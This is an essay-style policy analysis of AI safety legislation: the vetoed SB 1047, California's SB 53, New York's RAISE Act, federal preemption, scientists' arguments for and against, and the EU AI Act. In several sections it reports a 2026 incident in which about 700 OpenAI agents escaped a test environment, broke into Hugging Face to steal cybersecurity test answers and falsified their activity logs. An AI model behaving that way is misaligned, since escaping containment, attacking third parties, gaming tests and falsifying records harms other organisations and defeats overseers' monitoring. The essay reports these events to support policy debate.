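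Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to using a model's size as a proxy for its danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the public would have a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI was heading.

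His point about small models is partly right. A model of DNA with 40 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens needs about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is less than a fortieth of the bill's threshold. Such a model might be more useful to someone designing a virus than a much larger chatbot. The cost test would have made this problem worse over time. If $c$ is the price in dollars of one operation, the bill covered a model only if

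$$\text{training operations} > \max\left(10^{26},\ \frac{10^{8}}{c}\right)$$

At $1 per $10^{18}$ operations, the bill's two thresholds, $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million, are equivalent. If the price halves, developers can use almost $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a model before it costs $100 million, even though better algorithms would by then make each operation more productive. From 2027 the state agency could have changed the computation threshold every year, but it could have adjusted the $100 million only for inflation, so it could never have extended the bill to cheaper models.

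These reasons support widening the bill much more than vetoing it. A law that covers only the largest models still covers the ones most likely to have new and unexpected abilities, and the bill would not have stopped California from regulating DNA models as well. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* complains that Newsom criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to make changes. A year later, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

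The objection about basic functions is weaker. The bill would have put duties on a model's developer, not on a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions. The developer would have assessed the model as a whole, not each use of it.

Regulating AI by use makes sense for a system that screens job applicants, because most of the danger comes from the setting. It works less well for an AI agent that can break into computers wherever someone runs it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, argued that if developers build such systems unsafely, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with them, let alone on what the systems do. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, since it began in an internal test, before any customer had used the agents. SB 1047 would also have had a gap here, because its ban on unreasonable risk exempted training and reasonable testing, although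 its duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reports would have covered both.

Newsom's demand for evidence was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, because the argument that people could lose control of AI then rested on thought experiments and staged tests. But Bengio's International AI Safety Report warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, a warning the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted. The bill would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, through test records, audits and incident reports. It covered no model that existed when critics were attacking it, so acting early would have placed a fairly light burden on developers.

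### SB 53, the law California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a framework, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on their report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The United States Studies Centre reported that Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

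SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state sets no standard for what the framework must contain, but a company must follow whatever it publishes. This makes part of a voluntary safety policy binding. The company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

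The law goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This covers some of the danger that arises before a model is released.

Legislators cut a lot from SB 53 before passing it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the deletions, which include independent audits from 2030. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to follow the full rules, one with $500 million in revenue. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law became weaker after lobbying by the tech industry.

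The attorney general also lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department can only recommend that the legislature make changes. SB 53 is therefore less adaptable than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed partly for not being adaptable enough.

SB 53 falls below the bare minimum set by the professors' letter. It does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

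### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with support from Hinton and Bengio. That version was closer to SB 1047. It used the same thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and it barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

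Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. They cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

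| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in training costs | $10^{26}$ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory audits | Yes | No | No |
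| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept one advantage over California. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the state can tighten some requirements without passing another law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

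### The Hugging Face test

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they falsified parts of their activity logs. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and the attorney general opened an investigation.

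Most of SB 53's reporting categories require actual harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which sounds like falsified logs. But the deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI was testing hacking ability rather than deception, so that exemption may not have applied. The catastrophe requirement was probably the bigger obstacle.

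Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. The incident still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers is very different from causing $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure, but a group of agents escaping containment and breaking into another company seems like strong evidence of increased risk.

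It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI could already shut its agents down, so the shutdown duty would have added little. Reporting might have helped more, because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and a report within 72 hours could have brought the state in weeks before the attack. An auditor might also have found the weakness in the test environment. Outside researchers investigated afterwards, but OpenAI decided what they could examine, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards.

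### Newsom's second attempt

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how California could require some of what he had vetoed, including a kill switch and outside checks on companies' safety plans. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, linked the change to public alarm over the escaped agents. In the order, Newsom also asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents.

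The resulting recommendations, published in November, go beyond SB 1047. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training as well as before deployment. The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four expert advisers, had signed the 2025 letter for SB 813 with Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

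This is much closer to what Bengio had asked of the Senate in December 2023, especially the testing during training and the state's power to shut a system down. But the recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. Acting faster would normally require a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or emergency powers.

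SB 53 remains the main binding law on frontier AI in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a first step that gives governments evidence for later policies. The paper recommends that California make sure it hears about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. But the evidence may be hard to get. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

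### Federal preemption

In their August 2024 letter, the professors also wrote that strong AI rules would exist at the federal level "in a perfect world". But because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies, they thought state laws had "an indispensable role to play". SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

Their reasoning allows for some forms of preemption. A federal law that required licences and proof of safety could replace SB 53, and by their standards nothing would be lost. But their reasoning does count against blocking state laws before Congress has passed anything comparable, which is roughly what President Trump has tried to do. On 11 December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York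 Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department has a task force to bring these challenges, and Moses lists California's laws among its targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade the courts or Congress.

The professors supported their case for SB 1047 by pointing out that a California law reaches every large developer in the country. That reach is also the best argument for preemption, because it means Californian legislators in effect regulate companies on behalf of voters in 49 other states. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two Democrats in Congress who had come out against the bill, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna said that the federal government was better placed to regulate AI.

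Trump also warned in his order of "50 discordant" state standards, but that warning is less convincing for frontier AI. Only three states have frontier AI laws, and New York rewrote its own largely to match California's. A company that complies with California's SB 53 already meets most of the requirements of New York's RAISE Act, although it will have to report incidents to New York much sooner.

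## Why did other leading scientists oppose such bills?

The best-known scientific opponents of SB 1047 were Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. None of them objects to every law on AI. Li and Ng mostly argued that the bill would do harm whether or not its supporters were right about the danger, while LeCun thinks the supporters are wrong about the danger. Better evidence of risk would therefore weaken much of LeCun's case but little of Li's and Ng's.

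### Li on universities

Li published *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* in Fortune on 6 August 2024, nine days before the main amendments (Li, 2024). She predicted that developers would hold back because the bill made them liable for other people's misuse of their models, which nobody can fully foresee. She also expected programmers to hesitate to build on open-weight models that someone could switch off. Universities already have far less data and computing power than companies, and she predicted that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

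The bill could have hurt universities even though it would have put almost no duties on them, since hardly any could spend $100 million on training a model. Universities study models that companies such as Meta publish. If the bill had led Meta to keep its next model private, Stanford's students could not have studied it, and exempting universities from the bill would not have helped. Li also wanted a public "moonshot" in AI research, and a university with that kind of funding might have crossed the $100 million threshold itself.

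Bengio replied on 15 August that the threshold would spare start-ups and smaller companies, and that makers of cars and electrical appliances have to follow safety rules too. The shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, a limit meant to let open-source developers comply. On liability, Marcus pointed out in *Dear Fei-Fei* that developers wouldn't have to predict every use, but would need reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters.

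Bengio and Marcus made the stronger argument about the bill's text. Li's column doesn't mention the exception for models outside the developer's control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited this exception and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as evidence that he had listened to the open-source community. But Bengio didn't explain how universities would study models that companies no longer published. He thinks some models may be too dangerous to publish, and if he is right, universities will have to work without those models.

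The bill did offer universities a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Late amendments weakened that provision, and NetChoice (2024) and seven other industry and policy groups complained that only a feasibility study was left.

Li found it "most alarming" that SB 1047 ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. This omission is a reason to pass other laws as well. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

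### The dispute over open-weight models

Much of the public argument about open-weight models was about the "kill switch", but other clauses mattered more. Besides the $10 million cost test for fine-tuning, the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) set a minimum of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and anyone below either line had none of a developer's duties. Suppose a student fine-tunes an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters on 100 million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes

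$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{8} = 6 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

which is one 50,000th of the threshold. The student would have had no duties, and neither would a start-up that used a thousand times as much computation.

The company that published the original model had a harder task. Its safety plan had to explain how its tests covered later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It also couldn't publish the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "derivative" would cause a critical harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies that someone had combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. (Read literally, the definition left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, and so the cheap jobs that strip out safeguards. This was probably a drafting mistake, and the company's tests had to cover such changes anyway.)

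The same rule would have restricted open models more than closed ones once they became dangerous enough. Suppose two companies each have a model that, without its safeguards, could help a novice get most of the way to building a biological weapon. One company runs the model on its own servers, filters requests and bans suspicious users, so it can argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The other wants to publish its model. Someone will remove the safeguards within days, so the company has to show that the model is acceptable without them, and it probably can't. Supporters of the bill would say that the open model should face tighter restrictions because it is riskier.

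Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations that publish or host open models. The three organisations supported the aim of responsible development but thought SB 1047 needed significant changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Two years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That incident strengthened the general case for the bill, but it provides little evidence about open models, since it began inside a company that keeps its best models closed.

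Bengio told Li that he did not see open source as an end in itself. He gave the example of an open model that people were using to produce child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody can recall a published model, which is why publication is a bigger step than other kinds of release. The example is a weaker argument for SB 1047, because image generators of that period cost far less than $100 million to train and their output would not have counted as a critical harm.

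He concluded that a democratic process should decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". In December 2023 he had wanted a regulator to decide whether powerful open models could be released, which SB 1047 didn't require.

A simple calculation supports Bengio. Suppose five companies have similar dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

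$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

The chance rises with more companies, even if each is as careful as before. A regulator also makes mistakes, but it can apply one standard to all five. It can also reconsider a refusal the next year, while nobody can undo a publication.

The argument against letting a regulator decide is that officials are blamed for disasters but not for research that never happened, so they would probably refuse permission too often. A refusal also achieves less if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model a few months later. Someone who shares Bengio's fears could still accept losing some research on the few most capable models, but the case for controlling weaker ones is poor.

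### Ng's electric motor

Ng objected to regulating models at all. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), he compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every misuse, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. This might prevent guided bombs, but it would also prevent blenders and dialysis machines. Ng wants regulators to look at applications instead, because they can assess the risks of a particular use and ban the worst uses. He credits Narayanan and Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications.

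Many laws already work this way, and the approach suits medical software or hiring tools. Bengio answered that we don't let aerospace or pharmaceutical companies "grade their own homework." That doesn't fully answer Ng's point, because airliners and drugs are products with definite uses. A better answer is that the motor is only a small part of the bomb, and someone else has to supply the explosives and guidance, whereas an AI agent that can plan and carry out a cyberattack does most of the work itself. Governments also control some general-purpose products because of their worst use. Many countries, for instance, restrict who may buy ammonium nitrate, although most buyers are farmers.

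Ng writes that nobody knows how to make sure a model can't be adapted to harmful uses, and that there is no known defence against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safeguards. He thinks it would therefore be unfair to hold developers responsible for misuse they can't prevent. Bengio accepts the same technical fact but sees it as a reason for a developer to think very hard before publishing. Ng's conclusion is reasonable if the worst misuse is about as bad as a guided bomb, but much harder to defend if it could kill millions of people.

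Ng also found the bill too vague to obey. In a later newsletter, *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance* (Ng, 2024), he asked how developers could describe a model's possible harms under penalty of perjury when leading researchers disagreed about them. He worried that a jury might decide, years later, that precautions taken in good faith had not been "reasonable". And he expected lobbyists to capture the new Frontier Model Division, whose board of five could charge fees and change the threshold for fine-tuning.

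The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and the division, so Ng's criticism had some effect or was at least widely shared. The amendments kept the word "reasonable". Judges tell juries to consider what a company could have known at the time, but jurors who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This problem affects every negligence case, and doctors and engineers have long worked with it.

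### The researchers' letters

Many other academics in California also opposed the bill. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against it, as did postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, quotes them as calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They considered forecasts of AI risk and assessments of dangerous capabilities unscientific. They also expected the bill to lead companies to publish fewer open models, and thought its exemptions for such models were inadequate.

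Even someone who fears AI could accept the criticism of capability assessments. Under the bill, a company had to judge whether its model posed an unreasonable risk. If the tests are poor, a careless company can pass them by not looking hard for risks, and a careful one may withhold a harmless model. Representative Zoe Lofgren made a related objection in August 2024, that the bill directed companies to follow federal safety guidance that did not exist yet. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments two weeks later but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

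Bengio partly answers this in his column. He liked that the bill didn't prescribe particular tests, and he expected it to encourage safety research. It would have given companies a reason to pay for better tests, which they lack when nobody asks for the results. Poor tests are also a strange argument for releasing a model, since they are as likely to miss a danger as to indicate one that doesn't exist, though they are a better argument against heavy penalties for a wrong guess.

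LeCun signed a separate letter that asked Newsom for a veto. By mid-September 2024, *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) had 228 entries, nine of them from people who described themselves as professors. Many of the others were founders, investors or engineers. The letter is only a few sentences long and says the bill would stifle open-source development and small businesses. The signatories wanted regulation better grounded in evidence.

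Some of them added comments with better arguments than the letter. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote that open models are essential for AI research, including safety research. This version of Li's argument ought to worry Bengio, because researchers outside the large companies need a model's parameters to study how it works inside. If the most capable models stay closed, these researchers can only study weaker ones, and the companies would be checking their own work. A law could require companies to give independent researchers supervised access, but SB 1047 didn't.

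Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, commented that the duty of reasonable care would keep safety practices from changing. A company is safest in court if it does what every other company does, so nobody would try anything new. This is a serious problem if the risk is real, because current practice is then not good enough. But it is a better argument for a stricter law than for a veto, because a regulator could update the standards, or strict liability could make companies pay for harm even if they had followed common practice.

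### LeCun on systems that don't exist

LeCun doubts that the large language models others want to regulate could become dangerous in the way Hinton and Bengio fear. In a spring 2026 talk, he said it was "complete BS" that such models would reach human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). He thinks machines will need world models, which predict the results of an action, and that developers will have to train these on images, video and other data rather than mainly on text. If he is right, legislators can't know what future systems will look like or which safety features will suit them. In 2024 he compared demanding control over superhuman AI to demanding safe jet travel across the ocean in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet.

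The history of aviation doesn't really support him. Congress passed its first aviation safety law in 1926, and the government began to license pilots and certify aircraft more than a decade before the first jet engine ran. Those rules didn't have to anticipate jets, but when jets arrived there were already inspectors and accident investigators, and people were used to obeying them. SB 1047 didn't depend on human-level intelligence either, since a less capable model could still help someone attack a power grid.

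In their August 2024 letter, Bengio and colleagues also replied to investors who called the risks science fiction. If that were true, they wrote, companies should have no problem being responsible for preventing them. But a company has to pay for auditors, testers and lawyers whether or not the danger exists, and a legal duty with uncertain limits can deter people who have done nothing dangerous.

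LeCun also warned that premature regulation of research would strengthen the largest technology companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He blamed calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to develop AI safely. His warning about competition is plausible because compliance can take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If it costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of a $100 million budget but only 0.05% of a $10 billion one.

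The objection that regulation protects large companies from competitors is stronger against licensing than against SB 1047. Companies below the bill's threshold would have had no compliance costs, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Large companies rarely campaign against a law that would protect them from competitors, although these three might have preferred a different law that protected them more.

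### If the danger is real

| Objection | Does it still count if Bengio is right about the danger? |
|---|---|
| The feared systems don't exist (LeCun) | No |
| Risk forecasts and capability tests are unscientific (University of California researchers) | Not the part about forecasts, but poor tests remain a problem |
| Governments should regulate applications (Ng) | For misuse by customers, partly; not for a system that escapes during development |
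| The duties are too vague (Ng) | Yes, but better drafting could fix much of this |
| Rules entrench large companies (LeCun) | Yes, and more for licences than for SB 1047 |
| Researchers lose access to open models (Li and Gonzalez) | Yes |

The loss of open models is the hardest of these problems to fix by rewriting the law. Supervised access would help some researchers, but it wouldn't replace a model that anyone can download, take apart and improve. Supporters of restrictions have to argue that avoiding the danger is worth that loss.

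### What the opponents wanted instead

Ng told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for AI regulation were sensible but that SB 1047 was "not one of them". In his newsletter, he lists some that he would support, including a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standard ways to mark AI-generated content, and more investment in safety research and in red teaming, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses. These measures are useful, but apart from the research they have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

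Li had offered to help Wiener write a better law. On the day of the veto, Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a group of researchers led by Li to propose new guardrails. Her co-leads were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They released their final report on 17 June 2025, according to the California State Senate.

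Li and her colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They favoured public disclosure of how companies test and secure their models, outside evaluations, whistleblower protection, and an incident reporting system. They did not endorse a particular bill. They preferred to combine compute thresholds with other measures, which addresses part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

Although a critic of SB 1047 helped to lead the group, its reasoning about evidence resembled Bengio's. It argued that policymakers need not wait until a harm has happened, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The group was unsure whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but accepted that inaction would do great harm if they are. Bengio could have agreed with most of this, but he would have objected that the group did not propose licences, a requirement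 to prove safety before release, or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

### Who has changed their mind

Li later came to support such laws, at least partly. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, she and her co-leads welcomed it as a step towards the principles in their report. The law kept a compute threshold, which she had called arbitrary in SB 1047, but dropped the shutdown duty and liability for misuse, which she had disliked most. She may therefore have welcomed SB 53 because it was the kind of law she already wanted.

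In mid-2025 Ng supported a proposal in Congress to block state AI regulation for several years, which the Senate rejected. He thought legislators were likely to pass harmful rules while the technology was new and poorly understood. This position went further than his objection to SB 1047, because a moratorium can also block rules on applications.

LeCun still disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about the danger. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him in October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents with rogue agents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), whose title is LeCun's description of Dario Amodei, reports that in the same interview LeCun blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw,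 2026) summarises the message of LeCun's speech at the UN's Open Source Week earlier that year as that fears about AI are overblown, probably to bring in rules that would destroy open-source competitors.

LeCun is at least partly right about the sandboxes. OpenAI's agents escaped because the test environment had a weakness, and a more secure environment might have held them. But this supports the case for regulation, because inspectors find the same kind of ordinary security failure in laboratories and factories, and they can demand repairs without believing that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun's explanation also leaves out what the agents did after escaping, including falsifying logs.

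### Interests on both sides

Most of the scientists had something to gain or lose. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune. TIME reported that the start-up's investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Ng runs an investment fund for AI start-ups and sits on the board of Amazon, which had put $4 billion into Anthropic. His newsletter discloses the board seat in a news item about Amazon, but not in his letter about SB 1047.

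LeCun signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University, and the list of signatories doesn't mention that he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, who signed as Berkeley professors, had co-founded Databricks, a software company that released an open-weight model in 2024. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative to large language models, so he now has a financial reason to call those models a dead end. TechCentral.ie describes AMI Labs as open source, which also gives him a stake in the dispute over open source.

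Supporters had interests too. Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's reply to Li, according to a note under the column. A year later, Bengio founded LawZero, which could benefit from strict safety rules. Hinton, like Li, was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian company that trains language models. Russell's research centre received its first large grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's company xAI and had co-founded a start-up that sells AI safety tools. After critics pointed out that the bill might bring the start-up customers, he said he would give up his shares in it.

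These interests don't explain the disagreement very well. LeCun kept the same opinions after changing employers, and Hinton's investment in Cohere would, if anything, have given him a reason to oppose the bill. Such interests matter most when readers have to rely on a scientist's judgement, as with Li's prediction that developers would hold back. They don't weaken an argument that readers can check against the text of the bill.

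### What AI researchers think

The letters don't show how common either view is, because people choose whether to sign them. Surveys are a better guide, although the main ones covered much broader questions than whether to pass a bill like SB 1047. The most recent, the 2026 survey of 272 experts on AI risk, covered who was responsible for dealing with the risks, not which laws the experts wanted.

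The Pew Research Center published a more direct survey in April 2025. Between August and October 2024, partly during the fight over SB 1047, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences. When asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of the experts said not far enough, compared with 58% of the general public. But 53% of the experts also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Pew had no complete list of AI experts to sample from, so the figures describe only those who took part.

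The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, published its own survey a month earlier. The 475 respondents, most of them academics, were volunteers rather than a random sample. Seventy percent opposed halting work on artificial general intelligence until researchers have a way to control it fully. Yet 82% thought such systems should be publicly owned if private companies develop them, which would be a far greater intervention than anything in SB 1047. Judging by these two surveys, many researchers want more regulation than they have now but don't want to stop their work.

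Two older surveys covered safety research rather than law. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. 70% said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time. In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, with 524 respondents and a 17% response rate, 68% wanted a higher priority for AI safety.

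With response rates this low, the results depend on whether people who worry about AI are more likely to answer. If 15% of researchers reply and 70% of those who reply want more safety research, the true share could in theory be anywhere from about 11% to 95%. The extremes are very unlikely, but the result could plausibly be off by ten or fifteen points. A similar bias in Pew's sample would be enough to turn its 56% majority into a minority.

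## What did they want from the EU AI Act?

While Congress was holding its 2023 hearings, the European Union was close to finishing a broad law on AI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell wanted it to impose binding duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with self-regulation. The final text included most of what the scientists asked for, but it no longer required independent testing, and the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

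### The gap in the 2021 draft

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. As Boine and Rolnick (2023) explain in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, the draft relied heavily on a system's intended purpose to grade it. Software for sorting job applications would have been high-risk, so its provider would have had to test and document it. A large language model can sort job applications too, but it can also write poems or malware. It has no single intended purpose, so the draft put almost no duties on its developer.

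Russell said in his 2023 Senate testimony that he had given the Act's early drafting team extensive analysis, and had later advised members of the European Parliament and spoken to its committees several times. He also worked with EU officials on the definition of AI. He didn't say in the testimony what he had recommended, but his advice evidently didn't close the gap. He later asked the Senate for a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and the Act contains a similar rule. At another appearance in Brussels, he told members of Parliament that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

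The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve an EU law, and both tried to fill the gap. The Council added general-purpose systems to its version of the Act in November 2022. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) described the Parliament's version in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, an article in Le Monde by 14 specialists. Developers would have to manage risks and give full documentation to the businesses that build on their models. Independent experts would test the models before release and regularly afterwards.

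Within weeks, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, warned that the rules would drive innovative companies and investors abroad. LeCun also signed the warning as Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Fortune (2023). Separately, research institutions and developers argued in LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that the draft could stifle open-source research, which they considered essential for making large models safe.

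### The dispute of November 2023

Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed a compromise with stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) reports that talks broke down on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused. Eight days later the three governments circulated their own paper. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Developers would publish technical sheets on their models, with intended uses and the results of bias studies. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches.

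Bareis complains that this plan had no external checks or sanctions. That is slightly overstated, since sanctions were possible eventually. But a developer could have broken the code at least once without penalty, and someone who fears loss of control may find even one violation unacceptable.

Two start-ups developing foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had a lot to gain and lobbied their governments. Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's minister for digital affairs and, according to Social Europe, played a key role in turning the French government against the rules.

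Bengio, Hinton and Russell replied with two open letters, which they signed with Gary Marcus and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Marcus quotes both at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. In the first, they supported regulating the developers of high-impact models, and estimated that this would affect fewer than 20 companies worldwide. In the second, sent to the German government on 28 November, they argued that only the developer knows a model's training data, safeguards and likely weaknesses, so nobody else can deal with its risks properly. They also thought that self-regulation would be too fragile, because a single unsafe model could endanger the public even if every other company behaved well.

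Bengio also said that an exemption "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public", according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models.

The scientists' best argument was that rules covering only applications would hurt small businesses. If 5,000 companies build products on one model with a dangerous flaw, such rules make each company responsible for a flaw it probably can't find or fix, even though the developer could fix it once for everyone. In the first letter, the signatories warned that European companies would become "liability magnets". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized firms, also wanted duties for foundation models. This made it harder for the three governments to present self-regulation as good for European business.

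On the other side, O and LeCun published an op-ed with more than 150 researchers, entrepreneurs and business leaders, warning that the EU would over-regulate AI and kill innovation. According to The Innovator's *News In Context*, O wrote separately that European companies might lose access to models as good as their foreign competitors'. His concern had some basis, as Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty, although data protection law was the main problem. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), an industry association, cited a Commission estimate that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market. But that cost comes from the rules on products, which the three governments wanted to keep. Removing the rules on models would not have reduced it, and might have increased it by leaving small firms to do more of the testing.

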